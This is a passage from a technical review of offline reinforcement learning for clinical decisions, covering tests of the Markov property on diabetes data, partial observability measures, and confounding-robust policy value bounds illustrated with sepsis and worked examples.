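None of these safeguards would correct the vasopressor example, where half the patients received the drug and half did not. Both options have plenty of data, but the comparison between them is biased. If the missing information is in earlier records, a better summary of the history could correct the bias. If nobody recorded it, the analyst needs either an assumption about how strongly it could have influenced treatment or other measurements that serve as proxies for it. Researchers have tested the proxy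 approach on simulated sepsis patients whose diabetes status was hidden.

In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used hourly records from 47,144 intensive care stays to learn doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. A recurrent network summarises each patient's history, partly to reduce state aliasing. Two further networks estimate the value of each dose, and training is pessimistic because it uses the lower estimate. The method also penalises doses that differ from the clinicians' choices.

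Romero-Hernández and Camara trained one policy to reduce pain alone and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge, with ten times as much weight on deaths. Mortality was higher among patients whose treatment was closer to the pain-only policy, with a rank correlation of 0.119. For the policy trained on both, the correlation was −0.316. The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. The pain-only policy gave these patients more opioids, while the other gave them less opioid and more propofol. Neither policy had access to diagnoses, so they infer that both learned a proxy for these illnesses from the patient's history.

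The correlations do not show that either policy would change mortality. A policy trained to favour survival will tend to recommend the doses that survivors received, whether or not those doses helped. Romero-Hernández and Camara list confounding by indication, in which the patient's condition influences both treatment and outcome, as a limitation. Both policies also used recurrent summaries and the lower of two value estimates, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the reward, not the benefit of history or pessimism.

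### Whether coarse states can still give useful advice

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that is far from ready to recommend doses directly to patients. Sepsis treatment varies widely between clinicians, and they think a system that chooses among common treatments could narrow the range to more rational choices. They accept that four-hour steps are quite coarse and that this first model may have learned some incorrect decisions. They also point out that Jeter and colleagues used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so that study is weak evidence on whether others can reproduce the original results.

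The argument that coarse states can be useful has some theoretical support. Merging patients who share the same best treatment, and the same value for it, does not harm planning if the estimated effects are unbiased. Gottesman and colleagues recommend modest uses of these systems, such as suggesting small changes to existing practice, and want clinicians to check whether the states make medical sense. But the argument for coarse states supports a much weaker claim than the estimated value of 84.5, which implies that almost every patient would survive.

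Randomised trials have tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, which is to give less fluid and more vasopressor. The 2019 reply cites a trial in which early vasopressor treatment improved control of shock. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, review two later trials. In one, restricting fluids did not reduce mortality among patients with septic shock. In the other, earlier vasopressors with less fluid led to about the same mortality as more liberal fluids, and the investigators stopped the trial early for futility. These trials did not test the AI Clinician's individual recommendations, but they make it much less plausible that following its advice would nearly eliminate deaths.

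Nguyen and colleagues also describe ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, a trial with a personalised treatment group in which clinicians gave extra fluid only to patients identified as likely to respond to it. Patients in this group needed organ support for less time, despite receiving less fluid. Clinicians assessed each patient's response at the bedside, which can provide information that routine records lack.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examines clinicians' acceptance of recommendations based on the AI Clinician. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI advice affects treatment decisions. Whether following such a policy improves survival is a separate question. In May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported that most evidence on AI for managing fluids in sepsis was still retrospective, and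 called the lack of prospective randomised trials of "AI clinicians" a major barrier to their adoption.

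## Testing the Markov property in diabetes data

The developers of the AI Clinician checked the Markov property by measuring how long patients stayed in each state, but this cannot show whether a patient's earlier history affects which state comes next. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, developed a statistical test for that dependence. They applied it to records of people with type 1 diabetes, who have to decide many times a day how much insulin to inject. The test rejected the Markov property when the state contained one hour of readings but did not reject it with four hours, so they used the last four hours as the state.

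### Predicting forwards and backwards

Write $y_t=(o_t,a_t)$ for the observation and action recorded at step $t$. If observations are states, then

$$o_{t+1}\;\perp\;(y_0,\dots,y_{t-1})\;\mid\;y_t,$$

which means that once $y_t$ is known, the next observation is independent of everything earlier. Shi and colleagues assume that the reward can be calculated from the observations and the action, so it needs no separate test.

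The left/right example shows how the test works. The reward at x was 1 after going right and 0 after going left, and the logger went right in 80% of episodes. Given only x, the best prediction of the reward is 0.8, and the best estimate of the probability that the first action was "right" is also 0.8. In episodes that went right, the reward and the indicator for "right" both exceed their predictions by 0.2. In the others, both fall short by 0.8. The product of the two errors averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If the reward did not depend on the first action, the expected product would be zero, and its average over 1,000 episodes would rarely differ from zero by more than 0.01.

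In real data the analyst doesn't know which features of the past and future are related, so Shi and colleagues try many at random. They draw random vectors $\mu$ and $\nu$ and turn the records into waves, $e^{i\mu^\top o}$ and $e^{i\nu^\top y}$, whose real and imaginary parts are cosines and sines. The averages of all such waves determine a probability distribution completely. The forward predictor $\varphi$ and the backward predictor $\psi$ are

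$$\varphi(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{i\mu^\top o_{t+1}}\mid y_t=y\big],\qquad \psi(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{i\nu^\top y_{t-1}}\mid y_t=y\big],$$

and the test estimates the average product of their errors,

$$\Gamma(q,\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\{e^{i\mu^\top o_{t+q+1}}-\varphi(y_{t+q})\big\}\big\{e^{i\nu^\top y_{t-1}}-\psi(y_t)\big\}\Big],$$

where a larger gap $q$ compares events further apart.

Under the Markov property, this average is zero if either predictor is correct. If $\varphi$ is correct, then given everything up to step $t+q$, the backward error is fixed and the forward error averages zero, because nothing before $y_{t+q}$ helps to predict the next observation once $y_{t+q}$ is known. If only $\psi$ is correct, then given everything from step $t$ onward, the forward error is fixed and the backward error averages zero, because later records don't help to predict $y_{t-1}$ once $y_t$ is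 known.

This property, called double robustness, matters because learned predictors are always somewhat wrong. If x yielded 1 with probability 0.8 whatever the first action had been, a forward prediction of 0.7 would do no harm as long as the backward prediction was right. If both were off by 0.1, the average product would be only 0.01, since the errors multiply. Chen and Hong's 2012 test, designed for time series without actions, subtracts only the overall average from the past, so the forward predictor's error has a much larger effect. It also estimates that predictor by local polynomial regression, which works poorly with many variables. The theory of Shi and colleagues requires each predictor's typical error to shrink faster than $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of records. The product then shrinks faster than the sampling noise, which is of size $N^{-1/2}$. With 6,600 records, $N^{-1/4}$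 is about 0.11 and $N^{-1/2}$ is about 0.012, so the predictors can be fairly rough.

### The largest of 1,800 averages

Shi and colleagues used random forests as predictors and divided the recorded trajectories into three groups. They calculated the errors in each group with predictors trained on the other two, so that no predictor could benefit from having memorised the records it was tested on. With 100 random pairs of vectors, gaps from 0 to 8, and a real and an imaginary part for each, this produces 1,800 averages. For $n$ trajectories of length $T$, the test statistic is the largest of them after scaling:

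$$\hat S=\max_{b,\,q}\;\sqrt{n(T-q-1)}\;\max\big(|\mathrm{Re}\,\hat\Gamma(q,\mu_b,\nu_b)|,\;|\mathrm{Im}\,\hat\Gamma(q,\mu_b,\nu_b)|\big).$$

The largest of 1,800 noisy numbers will be well above zero even if the Markov property holds. To find how large it would be by chance, Shi and colleagues estimate the covariances of the averages, simulate normally distributed numbers with those covariances, and record the maximum each time. The threshold is a value that these simulated maxima rarely exceed. Shi and colleagues prove that the rate of false rejections approaches the chosen level as the number of trajectories or their length grows.

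A process has order $k$ if the last $k$ observations, with the actions taken since the first of them, are enough to predict the next step. If the test rejects order 1, the analyst combines the last two observations and the action between them into one candidate state and tests order 2. The analyst keeps lengthening the window until the test stops rejecting, then uses that window as the state. If the test still rejects at the longest window the analyst is willing to try, the analyst classifies the process as a POMDP.

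### Six patients over eight weeks

The OhioT1DM dataset contains eight weeks of measurements from each of six patients. Shi and colleagues divided the records into hours and used 1,100 hours per patient. Each observation contains the hour's average blood glucose, estimated carbohydrate intake and exercise intensity. The action is the amount of insulin, divided into five levels. The reward is zero if average glucose in the next hour is between 80 and 140 mg/dL and negative otherwise, for example −8.4 at 200 and −13.3 at 60.

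For orders one to four, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. Shi and colleagues tested at the 1% level, so the procedure rejected orders one to three and stopped at order four.

They then learned a policy for each order from one to ten using fitted-Q iteration, which repeats one-step backups with a regression model. They trained on three patients, evaluated on the other three, and averaged the results over all 20 ways of dividing the six. The estimated value was −90.82 at order one and −52.57 at order four, the highest of the ten. With the discount factor of 0.9, these values correspond to constant glucose levels of about 204 and 182 mg/dL, so even the better policy would leave patients above the target range.

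Most of this improvement comes from adding a second hour, which raises the estimate to −57.53. After that, the values vary without a clear pattern, from −63.77 at order three to −54.85 at order eight. Shi and colleagues give no margins of error for these estimates, so differences of a few points are weak evidence for four hours over two or eight.

Longer windows also make it harder to find similar records. Four hours of readings and the insulin doses between them come to 15 numbers, and few records have similar values for all 15. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) warns that using a whole window as the state can slow learning substantially, and uses a causal graph to look for fewer variables that still have the Markov property.

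### How firm the choice of four hours is

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis with three tests in *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series*. Their own test replaces the random forests with neural networks that learn the whole distributions of the next and previous observations, each given the present one. Averaging the waves over random samples generated by these networks gives the two predictors. The table shows the p-values for the first six orders.

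| Order | Random-forest test of 2020 | Deep generative test | Chen and Hong's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.240 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.243 | 0.915 |
| 6 | 0.092 | 0.421 | 0.131 |

All three tests reject order one, which is strong evidence that a single hour of data is not a Markov state. The evidence for exactly four hours is much weaker. At the 5% level, the random-forest and deep tests stop rejecting at order four. At the 1% level used in the original study, the deep test would stop at order two or three, and at the 10% level, the random-forest test would not stop until order ten. Chen and Hong's test stops at order two at the 5% level but firmly rejects order four. These two results contradict each other, because any process of order two also satisfies the condition for order four.

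Zhou and colleagues also ran the tests on simulated series whose true order was three. The table shows how often each test rejected at the 5% level in 500 runs of a linear model with three variables and 1,000 steps.

| Order tested | Random-forest test, adapted | Deep generative test | Chen and Hong's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| 2 | 95% | 86% | 12% |
| 3 (true order) | 76% | 4% | 13% |
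| 4 | 5% | 4% | 11% |

The adapted random-forest test wrongly rejected the true order in 42% of runs with 500 steps and 93% with 1,500, so more data made it worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it fails because Shi and colleagues designed it for decision problems, not for a single time series. In the original study's simulations of diabetes patients, the false rejection rate stayed close to the chosen level, but those simulations had 10 to 20 patients instead of six. Shi (2025) acknowledges in a later survey, *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, that the 2020 test sometimes rejects too often and calls the deep test's p-values more reliable. However, the deep test rejects too rarely in short series. With 500 steps, it rejected order two in only 26% of runs, so the procedure would usually have chosen too short a window.

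Even a well-calibrated test will not always find the right order if the analyst stops at the first non-rejection. At a fixed 5% level, it still rejects the true order 5% of the time, however much data there is. Ye, Zhu and Zhu (2024), in *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process*, propose to compare all the orders at once. They estimate the size of the violation, $R^{(k)}$, which is positive for windows that are too short and zero from the true order onward, and compute

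$$\frac{(R^{(k)})^{\eta}+c}{(R^{(k-1)})^{\eta}+c}$$

for a fixed power $\eta$ and a small constant $c$ that shrinks as the data grow. The ratio drops close to zero at the true order and equals 1 afterwards, so the analyst picks the order where it is lowest. Ye and colleagues prove that this choice converges to the true order, provided there is one among the orders considered.

Differences between patients and the time of day may also contribute to the rejections, along with the effects of insulin and food over several hours. The test treats the six patients as independent copies of one process. If they respond differently to insulin, earlier readings help identify the patient and so predict the next reading, even if each patient's own process is Markov, as in Grand-Clément's example with two kernels. Earlier meals may also indicate the time of day, which the observations omit. Adding the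 patient's identity or the hour to the observation would be a simpler fix than adding three more hours of readings.

### A tiger behind one of two doors

In the tiger problem, a standard example of a POMDP, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent receives a reward of −100 for opening the tiger's door and 10 for opening the other. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 in the usual version. In the experiment of Shi and colleagues, listening indicates the correct door with probability 0.7.

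After two sounds from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.84, and opening the right door has an expected reward of −7. After three, the probability is 0.93 and the expected reward is about +2. An agent that remembers only the last two sounds therefore never has good reason to open a door. No fixed window of recent sounds is a state, because an earlier sound always adds a little information about where the tiger is.

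Shi and colleagues simulated 50, 100 or 200 episodes in which the agent listened 20 times and then opened a door at random. At the 10% level, the test rejected the Markov hypothesis in well over half of the simulations for almost all windows from one to ten. It rejected more often with more episodes and less often with longer windows. When they added the tiger's true position to the observation, which makes the observation a state, the rejection rate was close to the chosen level in almost all cases.

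The test loses power as the window grows because an earlier sound adds less information. If the window contains only one sound, from the left, the next sound has a 0.50 probability of coming from the left when the sound before the window came from the right, and 0.64 when it came from the left. A window of ten sounds typically has seven from the tiger's side. The probability that the next sound comes from that side is then 0.67 or 0.69, depending on the sound before the window. A long window also leaves fewer comparisons in an episode of 20 steps. An analyst who stops at the first window length that the test doesn't reject could easily mistake this POMDP for a Markov process of order eight or ten.

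That mistake may do little harm in this problem, but in general a p-value doesn't measure how much harm it does. The covering condition for a valid lower bound requires a limit on how much the next-step distribution can still vary with the past, and a p-value of 0.068 doesn't provide one. The remaining dependence could be tiny, or it could be large but undetected because there were only six patients.

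The test cannot detect some kinds of dependence, however much data there is. For example, an earlier dose might raise the next glucose reading when the current reading is high and lower it by the same amount when the current reading is low, with both cases equally common. The products of errors are then positive in one case and negative in the other, so they can cancel when averaged. Ye and colleagues avoid this by squaring the discrepancy for each present situation before averaging. Zhou and colleagues describe another remedy, which multiplies the errors by randomly chosen sinusoidal functions of the records in between. They found that it needs more computation and has less power than their main test, so they kept the simpler test and accepted that it misses some violations.

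### Policy values that assume the order

The improvement from −90.82 to −52.57 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues evaluated each policy on the other three patients using one-step backups on windows of the same length as the policy's own. The order-one policy's value therefore comes from an evaluator that treats one hour as a state, an assumption the test had rejected. Such an evaluator can be badly wrong, as in the left/right example. The order-one policy's true value could be higher or lower than −90.82, and part of the difference between the orders may come from using different evaluators. The starting situations for all the evaluations also came from a simulated model of order four.

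A fairer comparison would evaluate every policy with the longest window, ten hours. A policy that uses one hour of data can be treated as a policy on ten-hour windows that ignores the other nine hours, so a single order-ten evaluator could score all ten policies. Its estimates would be noisier.

The simulation avoids this problem because Shi and colleagues could run each policy on the simulated patients and observe its return. In almost all cases, policies based on the order selected by the test did about as well as those of any fixed order, or better. The simulator was built as a linear model of order four, so this result supports the procedure for processes that have a finite order.

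### Patients who remember their last dose

Double robustness depends on how the logged actions were chosen. Shi and colleagues assume that the logging policy uses only the current observation or, when they test longer windows, only the current window. The patients in the OhioT1DM data made their own insulin decisions, and could base them on earlier doses they remembered, symptoms they felt and meals they were about to eat.

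If a patient injects less because of a large dose two hours ago, later actions contain information about the past that the current hour's record lacks. A correct backward predictor then no longer guarantees an average of zero when the gap $q$ is 1 or more, so an inaccurate forward predictor can cause a false rejection. Longer windows help if the patient's reasons are in recent records, but not if those reasons are symptoms or plans that nobody recorded. Such unrecorded factors can also bias the estimated effect of a dose while leaving the observations Markov, and no test of this kind will then detect a problem.

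### Two estimates of the same value

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, look for violations in values instead of distributions. One way to estimate the value of the policy that generated the data is through one-step backups, which rely on the Markov property. Another is to average the returns of complete episodes, which does not. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 moves from the first method to the second, and the lambda discrepancy is the distance between the action values at two settings:

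$$\Lambda=\big\lVert Q^{\lambda_1}-Q^{\lambda_2}\big\rVert.$$

In the left/right example, the two methods differ by 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, which exposes the merger at x.

Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero whenever each observation comes from only one hidden state, and that if any policy has a non-zero discrepancy, almost all policies do. In their T-maze, the agent sees a blue or red square at the start, walks down a corridor where every square looks the same, and must go up at the junction if the first square was blue and down if it was red. If it goes up with probability $p$ regardless of the color, complete episodes that begin with blue succeed with probability $p$, while one-step backups estimate that probability as ½. The discrepancy disappears only at $p=½$, but at $p=0.51$ it is 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from noise in a small log, and an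 offline analyst cannot change the logging policy to make it larger.

In another problem, called Parity Check, the discrepancy is zero for every policy. The agent sees two colors in turn, and the correct action depends on whether they match. Neither color alone predicts the reward, so every observation has an expected return of zero under both methods. Adding one randomly chosen bit of memory usually produces a discrepancy.

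Allen and colleagues also used the discrepancy to train memory, by having a recurrent network estimate values with two settings of $\lambda$ and penalising the difference between the estimates. On four hard problems, including versions of Battleship and Pac-Man with limited sight, the network learned faster and reached higher final returns than it did without the penalty. The agents collected new data as they learned, so the experiments don't show how well the penalty works on a fixed log.

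### Scores for the size of a violation

A third group of methods tries to measure how strongly the past matters. Mysore (2025), in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, uses a causal-discovery algorithm to find correlations between variables two or more steps apart that remain after accounting for other variables. The Markov violation score adds up the significant ones:

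$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\sum_{k=2}^{K}(k-1)\,|r_{ijk}|\,(-\ln p_{ijk})\,\mathbb{1}[p_{ijk}\le\alpha]}{N^2\sum_{k=2}^{K}(k-1)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of variables, $r_{ijk}$ is the remaining correlation between variables $i$ and $j$ at a distance of $k$ steps, $p_{ijk}$ is its p-value, and $\alpha$ is the significance level. P-values shrink as data accumulate, so the same dependence gets a higher score in a longer log, and scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

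In simulated control tasks, the score rose when Mysore removed important variables, such as a pendulum's angular velocity. It largely missed independent noise, even though noisy readings are generally not states, because earlier readings help work out the true situation, as the sounds do in the tiger problem. Adding such noise to every reading could ruin an agent's performance while the score stayed near zero. The score also uses linear correlations, so it can miss other kinds of dependence.

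*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) introduced a second version to handle nonlinear processes. A random forest predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A linear regression then tries to predict the forest's errors, once from the current step alone and once with two earlier steps added. The score is the fraction by which adding the earlier steps reduces the squared error, with negative results set to zero.

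Mysore tested this score on 16 combinations of simulated environment and learning algorithm, adding noise whose correlation from one step to the next ranged from 0 to 0.9. The score should rise with that correlation, and it did in seven combinations, most clearly for a simulated running robot with 17 measurements. It fell in eight and showed no clear trend in one. Mysore attributes the falls to the forest fitting the pattern of the noise as well as the dynamics in simpler environments, which leaves less for the second stage to detect. A low score is therefore ambiguous, and the method has no known error rates to help interpret it.

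Training agents with the most strongly correlated noise, which violates the Markov property, significantly reduced performance in 13 of the 16 combinations. Part of the loss may come from the amount of noise, because raising the correlation to 0.9 also makes the noise's variance about five times as large.

A cleaner experiment used CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for a maximum score of 500. With both velocities hidden, a policy that saw only the current positions scored 43, and one that saw the last three observations scored 500. The violation score was 0.42 on data from a trained policy but 0.002 on data from random actions, although the same variables were missing in both. Mysore suggests that a trained policy spends more time in situations where the missing velocities matter. If the policy that produced a log rarely reached such situations, the log could look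 Markov, and an analyst relying on it could misjudge a policy that would spend most of its time there.

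## Hidden causes that a Markov test cannot see

A log can satisfy the Markov property exactly and still produce a false lower bound. In this constructed example, each patient's condition is equally likely to be mild or severe, drawn independently at each step. The outcome is good exactly when the condition is mild, with or without treatment. Clinicians can see the severity, and they treat 90% of mild patients and 10% of severe ones. The log contains the treatment and the outcome but not the severity.

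In that log, good outcomes follow 90% of the steps with treatment and 10% of the steps without it. The rate would be 50% whether everyone or no one was treated, so the log makes the treatment look much better than it is.

Because severity is independent from one step to the next, the chance of a good outcome after treatment in the log is 0.9 whatever happened before, so a test of the Markov property cannot detect the error. More data only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. With 1,000 treated steps, a 95% interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.92, and with 100,000 it runs from about 0.898 to 0.902.

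Severity is a hidden confounder here, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the logged action and what followed. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), which deals with single decisions, notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible. The learned policy can act only on what was recorded, so it removes the link between severity and treatment that produced the 90%.

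This process has a single correct kernel for the new policy, unlike the merged observation in the left/right example. After treatment, the outcome is good with probability 0.5, regardless of history, but the logged frequencies converge to a different kernel. As in the constructed vasopressor example, penalties for rare actions don't help, because both actions are common. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that the state values learned by conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic method, also cannot handle hidden confounding in the data.

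### Limiting what the clinicians could have known

The ambiguity set can still cover the true kernel if the analyst limits how strongly the hidden cause affected the logged actions. The marginal sensitivity model, which comes from causal inference, expresses that limit as a single number $\Gamma\ge1$. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to long sequences of decisions. Write $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ for the share of logged visits to $s$ with action $a$, and $\pi_b(a\mid s,u)$ for the same share among visits where the hidden cause had value $u$. The model requires

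$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u))}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a\mid s))}\;\le\;\Gamma .$$

The hidden cause can multiply or divide the odds of each action by at most $\Gamma$, where the odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. If $\Gamma=1$, the hidden cause had no influence on the logged actions. In the example, the odds of treatment are 1 overall, 9 for mild patients and 1/9 for severe ones, so the true value of $\Gamma$ is 9.

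This limit on actions also limits the error in the transition probabilities. Among logged cases with action $a$, the value $u$ is over-represented by a factor of $\pi_b(a\mid s,u)/\pi_b(a\mid s)$. Correcting for this means multiplying by the inverse ratio, which the sensitivity model keeps between

$$\alpha=\pi_b(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\Gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta=\pi_b(a\mid s)+\Gamma\,\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big).$$

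The same limits apply after averaging over $u$. Kausik and colleagues use this to show that the true probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ times the logged probability.

In the example, $\pi_b$ is one half, so $\alpha=\tfrac12(1+1/\Gamma)$ and $\beta=\tfrac12(1+\Gamma)$. Let $q$ be the probability of a good outcome when everyone receives treatment. The logged share of good outcomes, 90%, can shrink to no less than $0.9\alpha$, and the logged share of bad outcomes, 10%, can grow to no more than $0.1\beta$. Therefore $q\ge\max(0.9\alpha,\;1-0.1\beta)$.

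| $\Gamma$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Lower bound on good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | Unlimited | 0.45 |

The lower bound first becomes valid at $\Gamma=9$, where it equals the true rate of good outcomes, 50%. An analyst who assumed $\Gamma=3$ would claim a rate of at least 80%. With no limit on $\Gamma$, the bound falls only to 45%, because half of the patients received treatment and 90% of those did well.

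A correct lower bound can still lead to the wrong choice. In the earlier vasopressor example, doctors gave the drug to 80% of deteriorating patients and 20% of recovering ones, which corresponds to $\Gamma=4$. At that value, the lower bounds on survival are 47% for treating everyone and 70% for treating no one. Both bounds are correct, since the actual survival rates are 82.5% and 77.5%, but a pessimistic analyst would choose the option with the higher bound and withhold a drug that helps.

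### The robust backup as a regression

For longer problems, the widened probabilities define an ambiguity set for each state and action, and the rectangular recursion then gives a lower bound. The inner minimum has a simple form. Let $Y$ be the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Nature wants the worst values of $Y$ to count as much as possible, so it gives them weight $\beta$ and everything else weight $\alpha$. The weights must average 1, which fixes the share of cases with the higher weight at $1/(1+\Gamma)$. The robust backup is therefore

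$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[Y]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid Y\text{ in its worst }\tfrac{1}{1+\Gamma}\big],$$

with both averages taken over the logged cases. At $\Gamma=3$ in the example, the worst quarter of treated cases contains all the bad outcomes, which are 10% of the total, and another 15% that are good. Its average is 0.6, and $\tfrac23\times0.9+\tfrac13\times0.6$ gives 0.8 again.

David Bruns-Smith and Angela Zhou build this backup into fitted-Q-iteration, the method Shi and colleagues used on the diabetes data. Their work dates from 2023 and now has the title *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*. In each round, one regression estimates the cutoff $Z(s,a)$ below which the worst $1/(1+\Gamma)$ of the values fall. A second regression then estimates the average of

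$$\alpha Y+(1-\alpha)\big[Z-(1+\Gamma)\max(Z-Y,\,0)\big].$$

This average equals the robust backup when $Z$ is exact, and it hardly changes when $Z$ is slightly wrong. The true cutoff maximises the average of the expression in brackets, and a smooth curve is flat at its maximum, so an error of 0.1 in the cutoff causes an error of order 0.01 in the backup. This matters when each patient has many measurements, because the tail of a distribution is then much harder to estimate than its mean.

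Bruns-Smith and Zhou assume that the hidden cause has no memory. Kausik and colleagues state the assumption precisely: the hidden cause at each step is a fresh draw from a distribution $P(u\mid s)$ that may depend on the current state but not on earlier causes, states or actions. An accident in the middle of treatment would be an example. For any policy that uses only the record, the transition probabilities are then

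$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_u P(u\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,u,a),$$

the same after every history. The hidden cause biases the log but does not turn the new policy's problem into a POMDP. One widened set per state and action therefore meets the covering condition, and memoryless policies suffice.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou tested their method on simulations and on longitudinal records of sepsis treatment. The sepsis test shows that the method can handle real data, but not that its bounds are correct, because nobody knows what the learned policies would have achieved. Bruns-Smith and Zhou also use the bounds as a starting point for online learning. The online learner can rule out values that are inconsistent with the logged data even after allowing for confounding, and experiment with the rest.

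Recent work applies the idea to larger problems. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modify the Deep Q-Network, a standard neural-network version of Q-learning, for high-dimensional problems with possible hidden confounding. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* derives a causal version of the one-step value equation from confounded data and uses it to add rewards that guide an agent as it learns online. Unlike a purely offline learner, this agent can correct its mistakes through experience.

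### The narrowest valid interval

Separate sets for each state and action can include combinations of transition probabilities that no single hidden cause would produce. Kallus and Zhou instead look for the exact range of policy values consistent with the log and the sensitivity model. They study the long-run average reward when the reward depends only on the recorded state.

Kallus and Zhou work with an unknown ratio $w(s)$, which is how often the new policy visits $s$ in the long run divided by how often the logging policy does. If $w$ were known, reweighting the logged rewards by it would give the new policy's value. The ratio must satisfy a balance condition: the reweighted flow into each state equals that state's reweighted frequency. With a hidden cause $u$, this condition contains the unknown probabilities $\pi_b(a\mid s,u)$, so many ratios may satisfy it for some permitted choice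 of those probabilities. Each such ratio implies a value for the new policy. Kallus and Zhou prove that every value between the smallest and the largest corresponds to some model that fits the log, so no method can narrow the interval without more data or stronger assumptions.

A linear program can check one candidate ratio, but finding the lowest and highest values is hard. The corresponding set of transition models is generally not rectangular. An exact reformulation exists, but its size grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, so Kallus and Zhou approximate the extremes by gradient descent. If the descent stops too early, the minimum it finds is too high. The rectangular recursion gives looser bounds but avoids this error.

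In their first experiment, a process moved between two recorded states with rewards of 1 and 2, and the evaluated policy had a true value of 1.5. The logger took the first action with probability ¼ under one value of the hidden cause and ¾ under the other, so its actions looked like coin tosses. These probabilities correspond to $\Gamma=3$, where the bounds contained 1.5 for every transition model they tried.

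The second experiment used a 3 × 3 grid with a hidden wind that the logger could sense. Kallus and Zhou varied the length of the log from 250 to 10,000 steps, with 50 repetitions. The estimated bounds converged as the log grew, but the error in short logs tended to be larger for higher $\Gamma$. An analyst who raises $\Gamma$ for safety therefore needs more data to trust the computed bound.

### Longer episodes, wider intervals

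Kausik and colleagues show how much uncertainty remains even with unlimited data by constructing two worlds with identical logs. In both, a hidden factor is either favourable or unfavourable at each step, and action 1 leads to a reward exactly when it is favourable. In one version of the construction, the factor is favourable 55% of the time in the first world, and the logger takes action 1 in 45% of favourable steps and 55% of unfavourable ones. In the second world, each 55% becomes 45% and each 45% becomes 55%.

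In both logs, action 1 coincides with a favourable factor in $0.55\times0.45$ of the steps, about 25%, and with an unfavourable one equally often, so it appears to be rewarded half the time. Always taking action 1 for 100 steps gives a total reward of 55 in the first world and 45 in the second. Any estimate of this total must be wrong by at least 5 in one world, although $\Gamma$ is only about 1.25.

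If the percentages differ from one half by $\varepsilon$, the two values differ by $2\varepsilon H$ over $H$ steps. For small $\varepsilon$, $\Gamma$ exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. If $\Gamma$ is unbounded, $\varepsilon$ can approach one half, and the value can then be almost $H$ in one world and almost zero in the other.

The upper limits on the error are less favourable. Kausik and colleagues prove that with $\Gamma=1+\varepsilon$ and memoryless causes, both the ordinary one-step estimate and the robust lower bound can be wrong by an amount of order $\varepsilon H^2$. Each step can misjudge the remaining reward, which is up to $H$, by a fraction of order $\varepsilon$, and there are $H$ steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, their proof limits the gap between the true value and the robust lower bound to

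$$H-\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\Gamma^{-2i}.$$

For an episode of 8 steps, this is 0.5 at $\Gamma=1.01$, 3.5 at $\Gamma=1.1$ and 6.7 at $\Gamma=2$. The largest possible return is 8, so the general guarantee is of little use unless the confounding is very weak. The actual gap depends on the data and can be much smaller.

One way to tighten the bound is to require the worst-case transition probabilities to stay the same throughout the episode. The standard recursion chooses them again at each step, and the worst choice may change as the end approaches. Kausik and colleagues prove that the fixed version, which is harder to compute, never gives a looser bound. In their comparison on a 4 × 4 grid with 8 steps and values of $\Gamma$ from 1 to 50, the fixed version was at least as tight in all 16 starting states and clearly tighter in some.

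The comparison also shows why the bound has to come from the data. For the starting state with the largest difference, the ordinary estimate was at most −0.7. Subtracting the general error limit, which is at least $32\varepsilon$, turns this estimate into a guaranteed lower bound, but at $\Gamma=2$ the result is below −32. The two data-based bounds were far higher.

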